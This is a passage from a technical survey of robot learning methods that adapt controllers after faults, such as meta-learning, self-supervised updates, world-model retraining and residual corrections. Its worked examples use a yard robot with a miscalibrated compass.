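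The robot had to find a red ball in a simulated home and succeeded in 84 percent of attempts with its camera at the usual height of 1.25 meters. At an unfamiliar height, it never succeeded without adaptation. It succeeded in 10 percent of attempts when trained with domain randomization, and in 25 percent with MAML and three images from the new camera. MAML helped much more when the ball had an unfamiliar color, with a success rate of 70 percent, compared with 10 percent without adaptation and 21 percent with domain randomization.

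Three images are very little data, and collecting them doesn't require random actions. But someone has to know what the original camera would have shown from each place. A simulator can produce both views, whereas a robot whose camera bracket has slipped has only the new one. An operator could drive the robot to a few marked spots where it had taken pictures before the fault. This would be a fixed probe, but the robot would have to reach those spots accurately despite the fault.

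### Learning which actions are dangerous

Meta-learning can also adapt a safety monitor. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, trained a network to estimate the risk of an action,

Q_risk(s, a) = E[ C(0) + γ C(1) + γ² C(2) + … ]

where C(t) is 1 if the robot violates a safety rule at step t, for example by hitting a wall, and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the run, so Q_risk is the probability of a future violation, with later ones counting for less. If the risk of the planned action exceeds a threshold, a *recovery policy* takes over and steers the robot back to safety.

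The network first learns from data recorded on many simulated robots with different dynamics. It then adapts to a new robot using a data set 10 to 100 times smaller, and continues to learn while the robot practices its task. In five simulated tasks, this reduced violations by up to half. The benefit was largest for running robots with a disabled joint. Compared with training one risk network on all the data, the benefit was small in the navigation tasks, and the results were comparable on the cart-pole.

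*MESA* (MEta-learning for Safe Adaptation) describes its first two phases as *offline*, but this only means that the networks learn from recorded data. A random policy made the recordings on the new robot, and they included 15 violations in about 100 time steps for one navigation task and 2,400 in 40,000 time steps for the half-cheetah. A quarter of the half-cheetah data gave nearly the same performance, but that is still ten episodes of random movement.

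Logs of earlier accidents could replace some of this data if other robots had suffered the same fault. The experiments changed only how the robots moved, so they did not test sensor faults. If a faulty sensor gave a robot the wrong position, even a correct estimate of Q_risk would describe the danger at that position rather than at the robot's real one.

The methods differ greatly in what they require after the fault has appeared:

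| Method | Change tested | Data after the change | Permission required |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | The same three as for NoRML | 25 rollouts with rewards | Action noise |
| NoRML | Rotated movements, false pole angle, swapped hips | 25 rollouts, or one for the half-cheetah | Action noise |
| Nagabandi and colleagues | Missing leg, slope, load, false pose | A few dozen time steps or fewer | Task actions only |
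| Yel and Bezzo | Error in the commanded roll angle | 50 data points at first | Task actions only |
| Luo, Sorokin and Ha | Camera height, color of the target | Three images with known original views | Fixed probe |
| MESA | Changed dynamics, such as a disabled joint | About 100 to 40,000 time steps, then further learning | Action noise |

### Faults outside the training range

A robot that has learned to adapt to one range of faults may fail to adapt to others. In the example of the yard robot with one adjustable number, training set the step size α so that one update corrects an offset of 15°. For any other offset δ, the same two trial runs lead to a correction of about 58° · sin δ. An offset of 30° gets a correction of 29°, which is nearly right. Offsets of 60° and 120° both get a correction of 50°, which leaves errors of 10° and 70°. At 180° the two runs earn equal rewards, so the update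 changes nothing and the robot drives away from the post.

The trial runs themselves may also become useless. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describe a robot that learns to search for a hidden goal. If the goals in training always lay within a certain area, the robot learns to search only there and never finds a goal just outside it. In their simplified analysis, the expected loss for a goal g is

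loss(g) = 1 / d(g)

where d(g) is the probability that a search run ends at g. A goal that the robot reaches in one of a hundred runs has a loss of 100, and one that it never reaches has an infinite loss.

Their remedy, DiAMetR, trains several adaptive policies instead of one. The policy at level ε minimizes the worst case over all task distributions q that are close enough to the training distribution p:

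minimize over policies: max over q of E_q[ loss ], with D(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

D measures how different the two distributions are. With ε = 0, the policy prepares only for the training tasks, and larger values prepare it for a wider range. The method creates unfamiliar tasks by learning a compact description of the training tasks and varying it beyond its usual values. A policy prepared for a wider range may adapt more slowly because it has more possibilities to rule out.

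After deployment, the robot must find out which of these policies suits its situation. It repeatedly picks one, usually the one that seems most promising, lets it adapt over a few episodes, and records the reward. In four simulated tasks, DiAMetR matched or outperformed three other meta-learning methods. Its performance fell as the test tasks moved further from the training tasks, but more slowly than theirs, so its lead grew.

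The selection took up to 250 rounds of several episodes each. If each round were two 100-meter drives, the yard robot could drive 50 kilometers before settling on a policy. It would also need a reliable reward. Only one of the four tasks changed the robot's dynamics, by adding wind, and none had a faulty sensor.

A compass offset can't exceed 180° in either direction, so engineers can simply train on every possible value, as Yang and colleagues did with the rotated movements. The objection is more serious for other kinds of fault, such as the motor magnet's error, which changes with heading.

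In the other experiments, adaptation worsened by varying amounts when conditions differed from those in training. The robot with the changed camera succeeded in 84 percent of attempts at camera heights within its training range and 25 percent outside it. With unfamiliar ball colors, its success rate fell only from 80 to 70 percent. In simulation, Yel and Bezzo weakened a propeller that had always worked in training. Their method still reduced the drone's average deviation from 27.05 to 2.61 centimeters, but it had to relearn its model 122 times, compared with nine times for a fault between two training examples.

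Nagabandi and colleagues varied the range of unexpected forces applied to a simulated arm during training. The model trained with the widest range of forces did best, and the one trained without any did worst. Three models trained with intermediate ranges performed about equally well under a constant force outside all of their ranges.

Both methods that adapt a model can detect when an update was not good enough. The drone's software compares each predicted position with the measured one and relearns when they differ too much, and the six-legged robot updates its model at every step. NoRML makes only one update. This difference may explain why adapting a model worked under unfamiliar conditions, but the experiments did not test its effect separately.

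### Adapting through memory

Some newer controllers adapt *in context*, through memory alone. Nagabandi and colleagues had already tried a version of this in 2018, using a recurrent network that learned its own way to update the model. In their simulations, it did well when a longer history was useful, but the version with gradient steps performed better overall.

LocoFormer, the walking policy for many robot bodies, can learn from a fall and walk differently on the next try without a gradient step. The policy for the platform with faulty thrusters also adapts through memory. Neither policy depends on action noise the way NoRML's update does, but neither was tested with false sensor readings.

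Of these experiments, the one on the six-legged robot with the miscalibrated pose comes closest to testing whether a robot can handle a sensor fault using only task actions. A more direct test would give a robot a compass offset of known size, let it adapt using only normal driving, and compare it with a program that estimates the offset and subtracts it. That program would be hard to outperform if the robot had working beacons. Meta-learning would be more useful for faults that the engineers had not described with a formula.

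## Can a robot adapt by predicting its own observations?

After a fault, a robot may have no reward, and its engineers may have no formula for what went wrong. It still has a record of its commands and of the readings that followed. A network that has learned how readings normally follow from commands can predict the next observation ô(t+1), and the robot can compare this prediction with the real one:

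error(t) = | o(t+1) − ô(t+1) |²

*Self-supervised* methods use this kind of error as the training signal. Nagabandi and colleagues' six-legged robot updated its model this way, but its planner still needed a reward function. Later methods try to adapt without one.

### Inferring the action from two observations

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, introduced the method known as PAD. It splits the policy into an *encoder* E, which condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers, and a *policy head*, which turns those numbers into an action. An *inverse model* I shares the encoder. It receives two successive encoded observations and infers the action that the robot took between them:

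a(t) = π_head( E(o(t)) )

â(t) = I( E(o(t)), E(o(t+1)) )

In simulation, the algorithm trains the encoder, policy head and inverse model together, using the reward for the policy and the error |â(t) − a(t)|² for the inverse model. After deployment, the reward is unavailable, but the robot can still compute the error because it has a record of its own commands. After each action, a gradient step updates the encoder and the inverse model to reduce this error. The policy head stays fixed, but its output changes because its input from the encoder changes.

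These updates may not help with the task. Robohub's *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment* (2021) says they rely on the assumption that the gradients of the inverse model's error are sufficiently correlated with those of the original training objective. PAD doesn't need action noise, because the inverse model can learn from whatever actions the policy takes.

Hansen and colleagues trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real Kinova arm with an uncalibrated camera. An ordinary policy reached its target in all 25 runs when the scene resembled the simulation, but in only 48 percent of runs on a tablecloth with more friction and 72 percent under moving disco lights. According to Robohub, the arm nearly regained its simulation success rate with PAD. This was early evidence that a real robot could adapt without a reward, but the tests changed the scene and the friction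 while the camera worked normally. In simulated maze navigation, the inverse model hurt performance.

### Testing the inverse model on the compass

Suppose the yard robot's beacons are correct, its compass reads 15° too high, and each action is a one-meter step in a chosen compass direction. If the robot commands a step at 40°, it moves at 25°. An inverse model that compares the beacons' position estimates from before and after the step infers a command of 25°, which is off by 15°.

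A simple encoder shows how this error could correct the steering. Let the encoder take the vector from the robot to the post and turn it by an adjustable angle ω, which starts at zero. The policy head commands a step in the direction of the turned vector. The inverse model infers the command from the change in that vector, so its answer is 25° + ω. The squared error for a one-meter step is

L = 2 − 2 · cos(15° − ω)

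and each gradient step with learning rate η changes ω by

ω ← ω + 2η · sin(15° − ω)

With η = 0.1, each update removes about a fifth of the remaining error. After ten steps, ω is about 13.4° and the robot steers within 1.6° of the correct direction, without using a reward, random actions or a list of possible faults.

But PAD also updates the inverse model, which could itself learn the rotation. If the inverse model also had an adjustable angle, with the same learning rate, each angle would settle at 7.5°. The prediction error would then be zero, but the policy would get only half the correction and keep steering 7.5° off course.

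The choice of action also affects whether an inverse model's errors reveal a sensor fault. The yard robot described at the start of the report commands a forward speed and a turning rate. An inverse model can compute the speed from the distance between two beacon positions and the turning rate from the change in heading. A constant compass offset changes neither result, so the inverse model may be perfectly accurate while the compass is wrong. A *forward model*, which predicts the next position from the current position, the reported heading and the speed, can reveal the fault from the same log because its predictions would be off by 26 centimeters for every meter driven.

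When the robot uses dead reckoning, it computes its positions from the faulty headings, so they match every prediction and neither model can detect the offset. L is already at its minimum when ω is zero, so driving further doesn't change ω.

### When the updates continue for too long

PAD's updates can also damage what the policy learned in training. In *A Geometric Perspective on Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation* (Bodnar, Hausman and colleagues, 2020), simulated robots adapted to changed colors for 50,000 steps. The encodings of the recolored images moved closer to those of the matching original images, as intended. However, the encodings of the original images also changed, so the policy head's inputs no longer meant what they had during training.

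The return on a cart-pole task fell from 555 before adaptation to 94 when each update used only the latest observations, as in PAD. It fell only to 491 when the updates drew on a store of earlier observations. When the researchers also trained the policy head to keep giving its original actions for the original images, the return rose to 567. A deployed robot would need recordings from training or access to the simulator to do the same.

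Adaptation can make a healthy robot perform worse. *RoboAda* (2026) compared adaptive methods for robot arms with changed dynamics. Only its own method and one other kept the original policy's success rate when the dynamics had not changed. This is a reason to wait for evidence of a fault before adapting.

### Matching new observations to old ones

Another approach is to make the encoder's output look the way it did in training. In *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (ILA), Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021) store encoded observations from the simulator for use on the real robot. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the stored encodings from the new ones. ILA then trains the encoder to make this harder, while the policy head stays fixed. It also adds a prediction error from a forward and an inverse model, both trained on the stored data.

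On a real UR-5 arm that had to reach a red disc, ILA raised the success rate from 15 to around 90 percent over 20 test episodes. Without adaptation, the policy moved the gripper to the edge of the table wherever the disc was. But Yoneda and colleagues collected the adaptation data with random actions, so the method as published relies on random exploration. They also used random actions in the simulator, because the simulated and real observations have to come from similar situations.

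Yoneda and colleagues also tested moved cameras in simulation. Moving the camera lowered the average return over several control tasks from 835 to 319. PAD raised it only to 326, and ILA to 412. The results varied widely, with standard deviations above 250. In another test with moved cameras, using only the prediction error and no discriminator lowered the return from 345 to 208. They suspect that the forward and inverse models gave misleading corrections because the new encodings were too far from their training data.

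*MoVie* (2023) reports better results from prediction error alone. Its method freezes a model that predicts how encoded images change, then adjusts the encoder until the predictions are accurate again. This worked well across 18 simulated tasks with moved, moving or shaking cameras and changed fields of view, but the study included no real robot.

Matching observations is a poor way to find a compass offset. If the yard robot drives in all directions equally often, its reported headings cover the full circle evenly with or without the offset, so a discriminator given only headings has no difference to detect. If the robot usually drives north, the offset moves the typical reported heading to 15°, and matching could remove it. But a new route that runs 15° east of north causes the same shift with a working compass, and matching would then introduce a 15° error.

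### Retraining a world model without rewards

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a robot's observations and rewards will develop. A policy can practice inside it, or "in imagination", without moving the robot. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, used this to adapt simulated space robots after severe damage. Their world model, DreamerV3, includes four networks that matter here:

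h(t) = f( h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1) )

ẑ(t) ~ p( ẑ | h(t) )

z(t) ~ q( z | h(t), o(t) )

r̂(t) ~ p_r( r | h(t), z(t) )

The sequence model f keeps a memory h of past observations and actions. From h, the forward dynamics model p predicts a compact description ẑ of the next observation. When that observation arrives, the encoder q computes its actual description z. Another network predicts the reward. The researchers first trained the model and the policy for 20 million steps in 512 parallel simulations with varied gravity, friction and mass.

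After the damage, they froze the encoder and the reward predictor, along with two networks that reconstruct observations and predict the end of an episode. The robot then repeated three operations:

1. It acted with its current policy plus a small random amount, drawn from N(0, 0.02), on each normalized command.
2. It updated only the sequence model and the forward dynamics, to reduce the gap between predicted and actual descriptions, D_KL( q(z | h, o) ‖ p(ẑ | h) ).
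3. It retrained the policy on imagined runs in the updated model, where the frozen reward predictor scored the results.

Each robot had 60 minutes to adapt, and the researchers repeated each test with three random seeds.

| Simulated robot | Damage | Steps in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rover on rough ground | Front right wheel locked, both steering and drive | 90,000 |
| Spacecraft following a moving target | 3 of 12 thrusters dead | 36,000 |
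| Arm driving a bolt into a nut | Screwdriver mount bent by 15° | 180,000 |

The unadapted policies failed completely in all three tasks. With the true reward, the adapted policies performed almost as well as policies retrained from scratch. Without it, performance also recovered quickly at first, but to a lower level, and then fluctuated and declined, especially in the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks.

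Orsula and colleagues attribute the decline to the frozen reward predictor. As the dynamics change, the model's internal descriptions probably drift away from those the predictor learned to score. Freezing the encoder can't fully prevent this, because the retrained sequence model computes the memory h, which both the encoder and the reward predictor receive. An operator could stop the updates once performance peaks, but without a reward the robot can't directly detect the peak.

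The added noise is small, but a strict ban on random exploration would rule it out. The noise was meant to show the model new movements of the damaged robot, and the study doesn't report results without it. Ordinary driving with working beacons would already provide the evidence needed to adapt to a compass offset, but a spacecraft with dead thrusters may need more varied movements. The method also uses much more data than a probe designed to detect a known kind of fault. Liu and colleagues allowed their arm only 30 steps before each task. With 2,048 policy updates per step, the spacecraft would make about 74 million updates in an hour, which is far more computing than space-grade hardware can handle.

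A robot could use an updated world model more cautiously, to choose among policies it already has. Santos and Tumer (2026), in *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment*, give the example of the Mars rover Spirit, whose operators drove it backward after a front wheel failed. A world model might have predicted that driving backward would now work better. But they conclude that world models have not yet proved reliable enough for robot teams to adapt this way in unstructured environments.

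### Using prediction error as an alarm

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) proposed using a world model's prediction error to judge whether a policy is still reliable. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used this error to trigger retraining. Their software compares predictions for the next 15 steps with what happens, and starts retraining when the error in the predicted observations or reward is more than three standard deviations from its recent average.

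Domberg and Schildbach tested this method on a real one-tenth-scale car after training in simulation. The car crashed at first, drove steadily after about eight minutes, and matched the reward it had earned in simulation after roughly 40,000 steps. The method retrains both the world model and the policy, and needs real rewards. Domberg and Schildbach warn that such learning has to repeat mistakes before it can avoid them, which usually rules it out where safety matters.

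A second test shows how the alarm can miss a fault. When the researchers put socks on the car's rear wheels, the car slipped and its reward fell by about 20 percent. The prediction error for its turning rate rose clearly, but the average error across all readings hardly changed. A yard robot with hundreds of laser distances could similarly miss a compass offset, because the offset affects only the predicted position. Monitoring each reading separately would avoid this. A compass that drifts by 1° a day could still go undetected, since the recent average would drift with it.

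### Which parts to freeze

*MoVie* freezes the dynamics model and adapts the encoder, which suits a sensor fault. Adapting the dynamics model and freezing the encoder, as Orsula and colleagues do, suits an actuation fault. When the type of fault is unknown, it may not be clear which part to adapt.

Suppose again that the yard robot commands 1 m/s and its wheel sensors report 0.8 m/s. If the sensors read 20 percent low and the robot retrains its dynamics model, the model learns that this command produces a reading of 0.8. A frozen reward predictor still scores a reading of 1 highest, so the policy learns to drive too fast. If the motors are weak and the robot adapts its encoder, the encoder learns to treat 0.8 as 1, and the robot stays slow. The prediction error falls to zero in both cases, even though the robot has adapted the wrong part.

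In *Juno*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrain both the image encoder and the dynamics model, because they found that a frozen encoder becomes unreliable under strong noise or sudden lighting changes. Their robot arm learns the dynamics from all its attempts, since failed ones also show the effects of its actions, and then retrains the policy only on successful attempts. On a simulated benchmark, this adaptation raised the success rate from 68.5 to 72.7 percent. The method uses no reward, but it still needs a way to verify which attempts succeeded, and a faulty sensor could corrupt that check.

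Leaving failed attempts out of the adaptation data is risky. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) adapted a world model only to successful attempts at a task with a cup. By an automatic measure, the model then predicted success-like outcomes for 65 of 71 attempts that had failed. A policy trained in such a model could be rewarded for actions that fail on the robot.

### A reward predictor that reads the faulty sensor

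A frozen reward predictor can fail even if the world model's predictions are perfect. Suppose that in training, the yard robot earned a reward for each meter it moved toward the post. With a working compass, the predictor can compute this progress either from the change in beacon position or from the robot's speed and the angle between its heading and the direction to the post. Both methods give the same answer in training, so the engineers may not know which one the predictor learned.

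Now the compass reads 15° too high, and the world model has correctly learned that the robot moves 15° to the left of its reported heading. If the reward predictor relies on position, imagined drives that steer 15° to the right score best, and the policy learns to compensate for the fault. If it relies on the heading, imagined drives in which the compass reading matches the direction of the post score best, and the policy learns to keep making the original mistake.

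Retraining can't help when the false reading is of the goal itself. If the arm's sensors place the bolt 3 millimeters from its true position, a reward predictor that uses that reading gives the highest score when the screwdriver is 3 millimeters off. NoRML's learned advantage is less prone to this problem, because its training can include faulty readings while the simulator scores the adapted policy by the true state. Engineers could also train a reward predictor with simulated sensor faults and true rewards, but the predictor would still need some reading that reveals the fault.

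A frozen critic has a similar weakness. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) freeze the critic and adjust the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly. Their method, TEMPO, also favors actions for which the critic's prediction is less certain, to avoid trusting overconfident ratings. It needs neither rewards nor action noise, and it improved a real Go2's walking with a 2 or 3 kg weight on one calf. But the critic receives the same observations as the policy, including the faulty compass heading. The policy already takes actions that the critic rates highly for whatever heading it receives, so TEMPO would probably leave the steering almost unchanged.

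### Changed images, changed dynamics and sensor faults

The experiments cover different changes, and most of them are not sensor faults.

| Method | What adapts after deployment | Changes tested | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD (Hansen and colleagues) | Encoder and inverse model | Images and dynamics | Arm |
| ILA (Yoneda and colleagues) | Encoder | Images, including moved cameras | Arm, without a deliberately moved camera |
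| *MoVie* | Encoder | Camera position and field of view | None |
| Orsula and colleagues | Dynamics, then policy | Dynamics | None |
| Domberg and Schildbach | World model and policy, with rewards | Dynamics | Model car |
| Zhu and colleagues | World model, then policy | Images, objects and working height | Arm |
| TEMPO (Alfarra and colleagues) | Policy | Dynamics | Go2 |

The simulated camera tests are the closest evidence, because a camera that has moved on its mount has a sensor fault. The bent screwdriver is also related, because the arm's joint angles no longer give the true position of the tool's tip, even though the joint sensors are accurate. None of these methods was tested with a constant offset in a compass, gyroscope or joint sensor.

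A method that adapts to a moved camera may not adapt to such a heading offset. Moving the camera changes thousands of pixels at once, often into patterns the encoder has never processed, so the robot gets many more signs of a fault than it would from a single false heading.

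## What can a correction added to an unchanged controller do?

Retraining even part of a policy can change behavior that engineers have already tested. A more cautious option is to leave the whole policy frozen and add a correction u to its output:

a(t) = π(o(t)) + u(t), with |u(t)| ≤ ε

Engineers call u a *residual*. The limit ε determines how far u can move an action from the tested policy's output, and setting u to zero immediately restores the original controller. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) adds that the method works with any kind of policy and that a small residual keeps learning stable while the robot explores.

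### A controller modeled on the cerebellum

Many residuals learn by trial and error, which a ban on random exploration rules out. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describe one that doesn't. They modeled it loosely on the cerebellum, the part of the brain that makes fast corrections to movement. For a running robot it works as follows:

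1. Before deployment, engineers run the frozen policy in a simulation without faults and record the joint angles and speeds over the gait.
2. During use, the software works out which phase of the gait the robot is in, looks up the recorded values for that phase, and computes an error r = (difference in joint speed) + Λ · (difference in joint angle), where Λ is a fixed weight for each joint.
3. A fixed random network turns the joint readings and the recorded acceleration into 2,500 numbers. A filter then emphasizes recent changes in them, which gives a list Φ.
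4. The correction is u = g · (W_fast + W_slow) · Φ. At each step, both sets of weights W change in proportion to r · Φᵀ, unless the error is very small.

The fast weights learn 25 times as quickly as the slow ones but gradually decay. The slow weights don't decay, so they accumulate whatever correction the robot always needs.

The factor g controls how much influence the correction has. The software keeps a moving average of the reward and raises g when this average falls clearly below its best value so far. It also adjusts its settings after 100 steps without improvement. Otherwise the settings return to their normal values.

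Two rules limit the correction. On the half-cheetah, it can change each motor command by at most 0.15, where a full command is 1. A *directional gate* entirely blocks any correction that opposes the policy's action, meaning that their dot product is negative.

If a fault lasts, engineers can make the correction permanent. They record Φ and the corrections from the slow weights, fit a fixed matrix W to them by ridge regression,

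minimize over W: Σ |u − W · Φ|² + λ · |W|²

and switch the learning off. Jayasinghe and colleagues call this *consolidation*. On the half-cheetah, it generally matched or exceeded the learning version. But they fitted a separate matrix for every type and severity of fault and tested it only on that fault, so a fault that got worse would need a new one.

The table gives average returns for one moderate fault of each type, first with the frozen policy alone and then with the learning correction.

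| Simulated robot | Weak motors | Stiffer joints | Higher friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,612 → 7,239 | 5,093 → 7,502 | 11,958 → 19,517 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4,542 → 5,622 | 3,816 → 4,728 | 3,796 → 4,551 |
| Humanoid | 8,168 → 13,981 | 10,108 → 15,282 | 11,099 → 19,825 |

The gains range from 20 to 100 percent. The abstract's figures, up to 66 percent for the half-cheetah and 53 percent for the humanoid, don't match any of them. Returns also varied a lot between the 30 runs, and the ant's 20 percent gain under higher friction could be due to chance.

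For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on these kinds of fault, together with a network that identified the current fault from recent data. This policy beat the residual on the half-cheetah with weak motors and with stiff joints, but it did worse on the ant and the humanoid than the frozen policy without any correction.

The correction helped the half-cheetah at every severity tested, including motors at 40 percent of their strength. It helped the ant at all levels of motor weakness but not with the most severe friction and joint faults. Under some severe faults, the humanoid performed worse with the correction than with the frozen policy alone. The humanoid tests weakened or stiffened only the hips, knees and ankles, because comparable faults throughout the body made the robot collapse almost at once with or without a correction.

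All of these faults were in the motors, the body or the ground. None was in a sensor, and all were simulated.

### How fast the robot recovers

In a second paper, *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) measured how long recovery takes. Their new gate checks each motor command separately and weakens only the parts of the correction that oppose the policy. It also gives the correction more influence the further performance has fallen, and at joints with a lasting error.

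In simulation, the change came at step 500 of a 5,000-step run. The table shows how many steps the smoothed reward took to regain half of what it had lost.

| Robot | Change | Frozen policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | Motors at 76 percent | Over 4,500 | 3,962 |
| Go1 | Mass up 15 percent | 1,950 | 168 |
| Go1 | Friction × 2.1 | Over 4,500 | 189 |
| Cassie (two legs) | Mass up 15 percent | 1,351 | 601 |
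| Cassie | Friction × 1.4 | 2,800 | 142 |
| H1 (humanoid) | Mass up 15 percent | 298 | 116 |
| H1 | Friction × 1.3 | 465 | 373 |
| ViperX arm (real) | Commands scaled | 498 | 401 |
| ViperX arm (real) | Small commands ignored | 556 | 528 |

The abstract again gives a different result, a reduction of up to 48 percent for Cassie, while these figures imply 56 and 95 percent. The results on the real arm are weak evidence. Each comes from ten trials whose recovery times varied by about 200 to 300 steps, so the differences could be due to chance. A real wheeled robot, the Scout Mini, recovered in 86 steps instead of 1,000, but this was a single trial.

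Recovery can be fast but incomplete. With weak motors, the Go1 ended at 67 percent of its normal reward with the correction and 43 percent without it. The correction also didn't extend the range of motor faults the Go1 could withstand. Under the most severe fault, the robot failed with or without the correction.

The gate affected recovery time more than the size of the network did. With higher friction, an unrestricted residual didn't recover within 4,500 steps. It recovered in 3,834 steps with a limit on the residual's size, 448 with the directional rule, and 189 with the full gate. Quadrupling the number of features to 10,000 slowed recovery to 339 steps.

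### Why these methods could fail on a faulty sensor

Both controllers compare measured movements with a target, so a wrong measurement produces a wrong correction. If an elbow sensor reads 4° too high, the software pushes a correctly moving elbow 4° too low. If the reward then falls, the software gives this harmful correction more influence.

The directional rules cause a different problem. They assume that the policy's action is still roughly right, which Jayasinghe and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose that the yard robot's policy outputs a velocity vector v relative to compass north, and the compass reads 15° too high. The robot should turn v by 15° to the right, so the correction is u = Rv − v, where R is that rotation. The dot product is

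v · u = |v|² · (cos 15° − 1) = −0.034 · |v|²

This is negative, as it would be for any rotation, so the first gate blocks the exact correction needed. It would allow a purely sideways correction, but one large enough to turn the robot by 15° would also make it 3.5 percent faster.

The second gate's effect depends on the direction of travel. If the gate removed opposing components completely, a robot heading north would still turn by 14.5°, but one heading northeast would turn by only 5.8°, because the correction has to reduce its northward speed. The published gate may keep part of the opposing component, so it could limit the turn less.

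A residual needs information that the fault hasn't corrupted. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) notes that many add-on corrections depend on the same observations as the policy. But a residual can use a sensor that the policy never had. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) describes one for a robot arm that takes force readings as an extra input and leaves the original network unchanged. A residual for the yard robot could use the direction of travel computed from the beacons.

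### When a constant correction is enough

Let o′ be the false observation and F⁻¹(o′) the true one recovered from it. An output correction undoes the fault completely if

u = π(F⁻¹(o′)) − π(o′)

This requires that the true observation be recoverable from the false one. The right correction also depends on how the policy responds to both observations. If F were known, it would be simpler to correct the reading before the policy receives it.

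For ideal steering toward a goal, the correction u can be a constant. If the policy outputs a compass direction in which to drive, adding 15° to that direction cancels the error of a compass that reads 15° too high. A constant also works if the policy outputs a turning rate proportional to the angle between the reported heading and the direction of the post. For example, if the policy commands 2° per second for every degree of that angle, adding 30° per second to the right cancels the same 15° error.

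Real controllers have limits, so suppose the policy never commands more than 30° per second in either direction. The rates in the table are in degrees per second, and positive numbers mean right.

| True direction of the post from the robot's nose | Correct turning rate | Policy's output with the faulty compass | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40° | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| −10° | −20 | −30 | +10 |
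| 0° | 0 | −30 | +30 |
| +10° | +20 | −10 | +30 |
| +20° | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| +40° | +30 | +30 | 0 |

The constant correction of +30 works when the post is straight ahead or slightly to the right. When the post is 10° or 40° to the left, the correction cancels the policy's command, so the robot doesn't turn and drives past the post. The correction needed therefore depends on the state, even for this simple policy. A neural network can respond to a false reading far less regularly, which would make the correction harder to learn.

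When a robot's laser scanner is rotated, the correction added to the controller must depend on the robot's state, even if the steering is ideal. On open ground, the correction is zero because the robot has the correct goal position and should drive straight there. Near an obstacle, the correction depends on where the obstacle is.

Hirschowitz and Ramos (2026), in *Warp*, compared different forms of output correction on four simulated robot-arm tasks with changed masses or a tighter hole. Each correction could depend on the state and was trained from rewards over 2 million steps. Shifting the commands recovered 21 percent of the lost return, shifting and scaling them recovered 34 percent, and remapping them through a learned curve recovered 88 percent. With a different training algorithm, the ranking varied by task. None of the changes tested was a sensor fault.

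For a changed camera, Liu and colleagues don't rely on corrected commands. They train an adapter that attaches to the frozen network itself.

### Learning from judgments such as "more to the left"

A person watching the robot may be able to tell which way its steering is wrong without knowing why. Schiavi and colleagues use such judgments in CueLearner. For each action, a judge says that it was right, or that the robot should have gone further to the left or right. A network φ learns to turn a situation s and an action a into a small step in the suggested direction:

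minimize: average of |φ(s, a) − ε · h|²

Here h is +1 for one direction, −1 for the other and 0 if the action was right. For adapting a navigation policy, the step size ε was 2°. The software then improves the frozen policy's action repeatedly,

a(k+1) = a(k) + φ(s, a(k))

until it hardly changes or reaches a limit. The judges also rate the improved actions, so that the network learns where to stop.

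In the test with the laser scanner rotated by 15°, about 500 judgments raised the success rate from 72 to 82 percent, still short of the original 93. The collision rate fell from 24 to 15 percent. The researchers used a path planner in the simulator as the judge instead of a person so that they could repeat the tests many times, and it presumably made fewer mistakes than a tired operator would. In another experiment, people gave 500 judgments in under 40 minutes, but they were helping to train a new policy for a real robot with a fault-free scanner.

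The rotated scan still showed nearly all of the obstacles, so missing information probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. The network had to learn from 500 examples how the right correction depends on about 270 distances. The researchers also limited corrections to 60° on either side of the policy's choice and don't report testing the rotated scanner with a wider limit.

They found that a 60° limit was too tight in their test with a healthy scanner in unfamiliar surroundings. Within that limit, even the path planner raised success only from 68 to 73 percent, compared with 93 percent when it could choose any direction. A robot that heads straight for a goal behind a wall may first have to turn away from the goal to reach the doorway. The learned corrections lowered success to 65 percent with the limit and 61 percent without it, and raised the collision rate from 4 percent to 8 percent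 with the limit and 21 percent without it. The method suits small local corrections better than finding a new route.

### Corrections by hand

A person can correct a robot's movements as well as judge them. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When, Where, and What to Correct* on a real humanoid's arm, which had to stack trays, insert a marker into a groove and stack cups. In 8 to 10 runs per task, a person used a handheld controller to add corrections to the frozen policy's movements.

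Training a network to copy those corrections didn't help. It succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, compared with 12 for the frozen policy alone. For the trays, it succeeded in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 7 for the frozen policy, though with so few trials that drop could be chance.

Singh and colleagues used the same data to decide when to correct and in which directions. A network learned to recognize the moments just before the person intervened. The person's corrections lay almost entirely along two or three combinations of the seven joint movements. The robot then tried small corrections along these combinations, one per run, and learned from rewards which ones worked. This raised success to 27 of 36 trials.

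The robot does explore during the trials, although the person's corrections restrict where and how. An operator who permits only task actions would have to forbid these trials. The sensors were intact, so the experiment shows how to correct imprecise movements, not false readings.

### A teacher that receives only the reward

*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) takes the very different approach of training policies whose only inputs are past rewards and actions, so they do not use the observations altered by the fault. Such a policy continues as before while the reward stays high and steers differently when it drops. A new camera or a moved sensor does not affect the policy, provided the reward stays correct.

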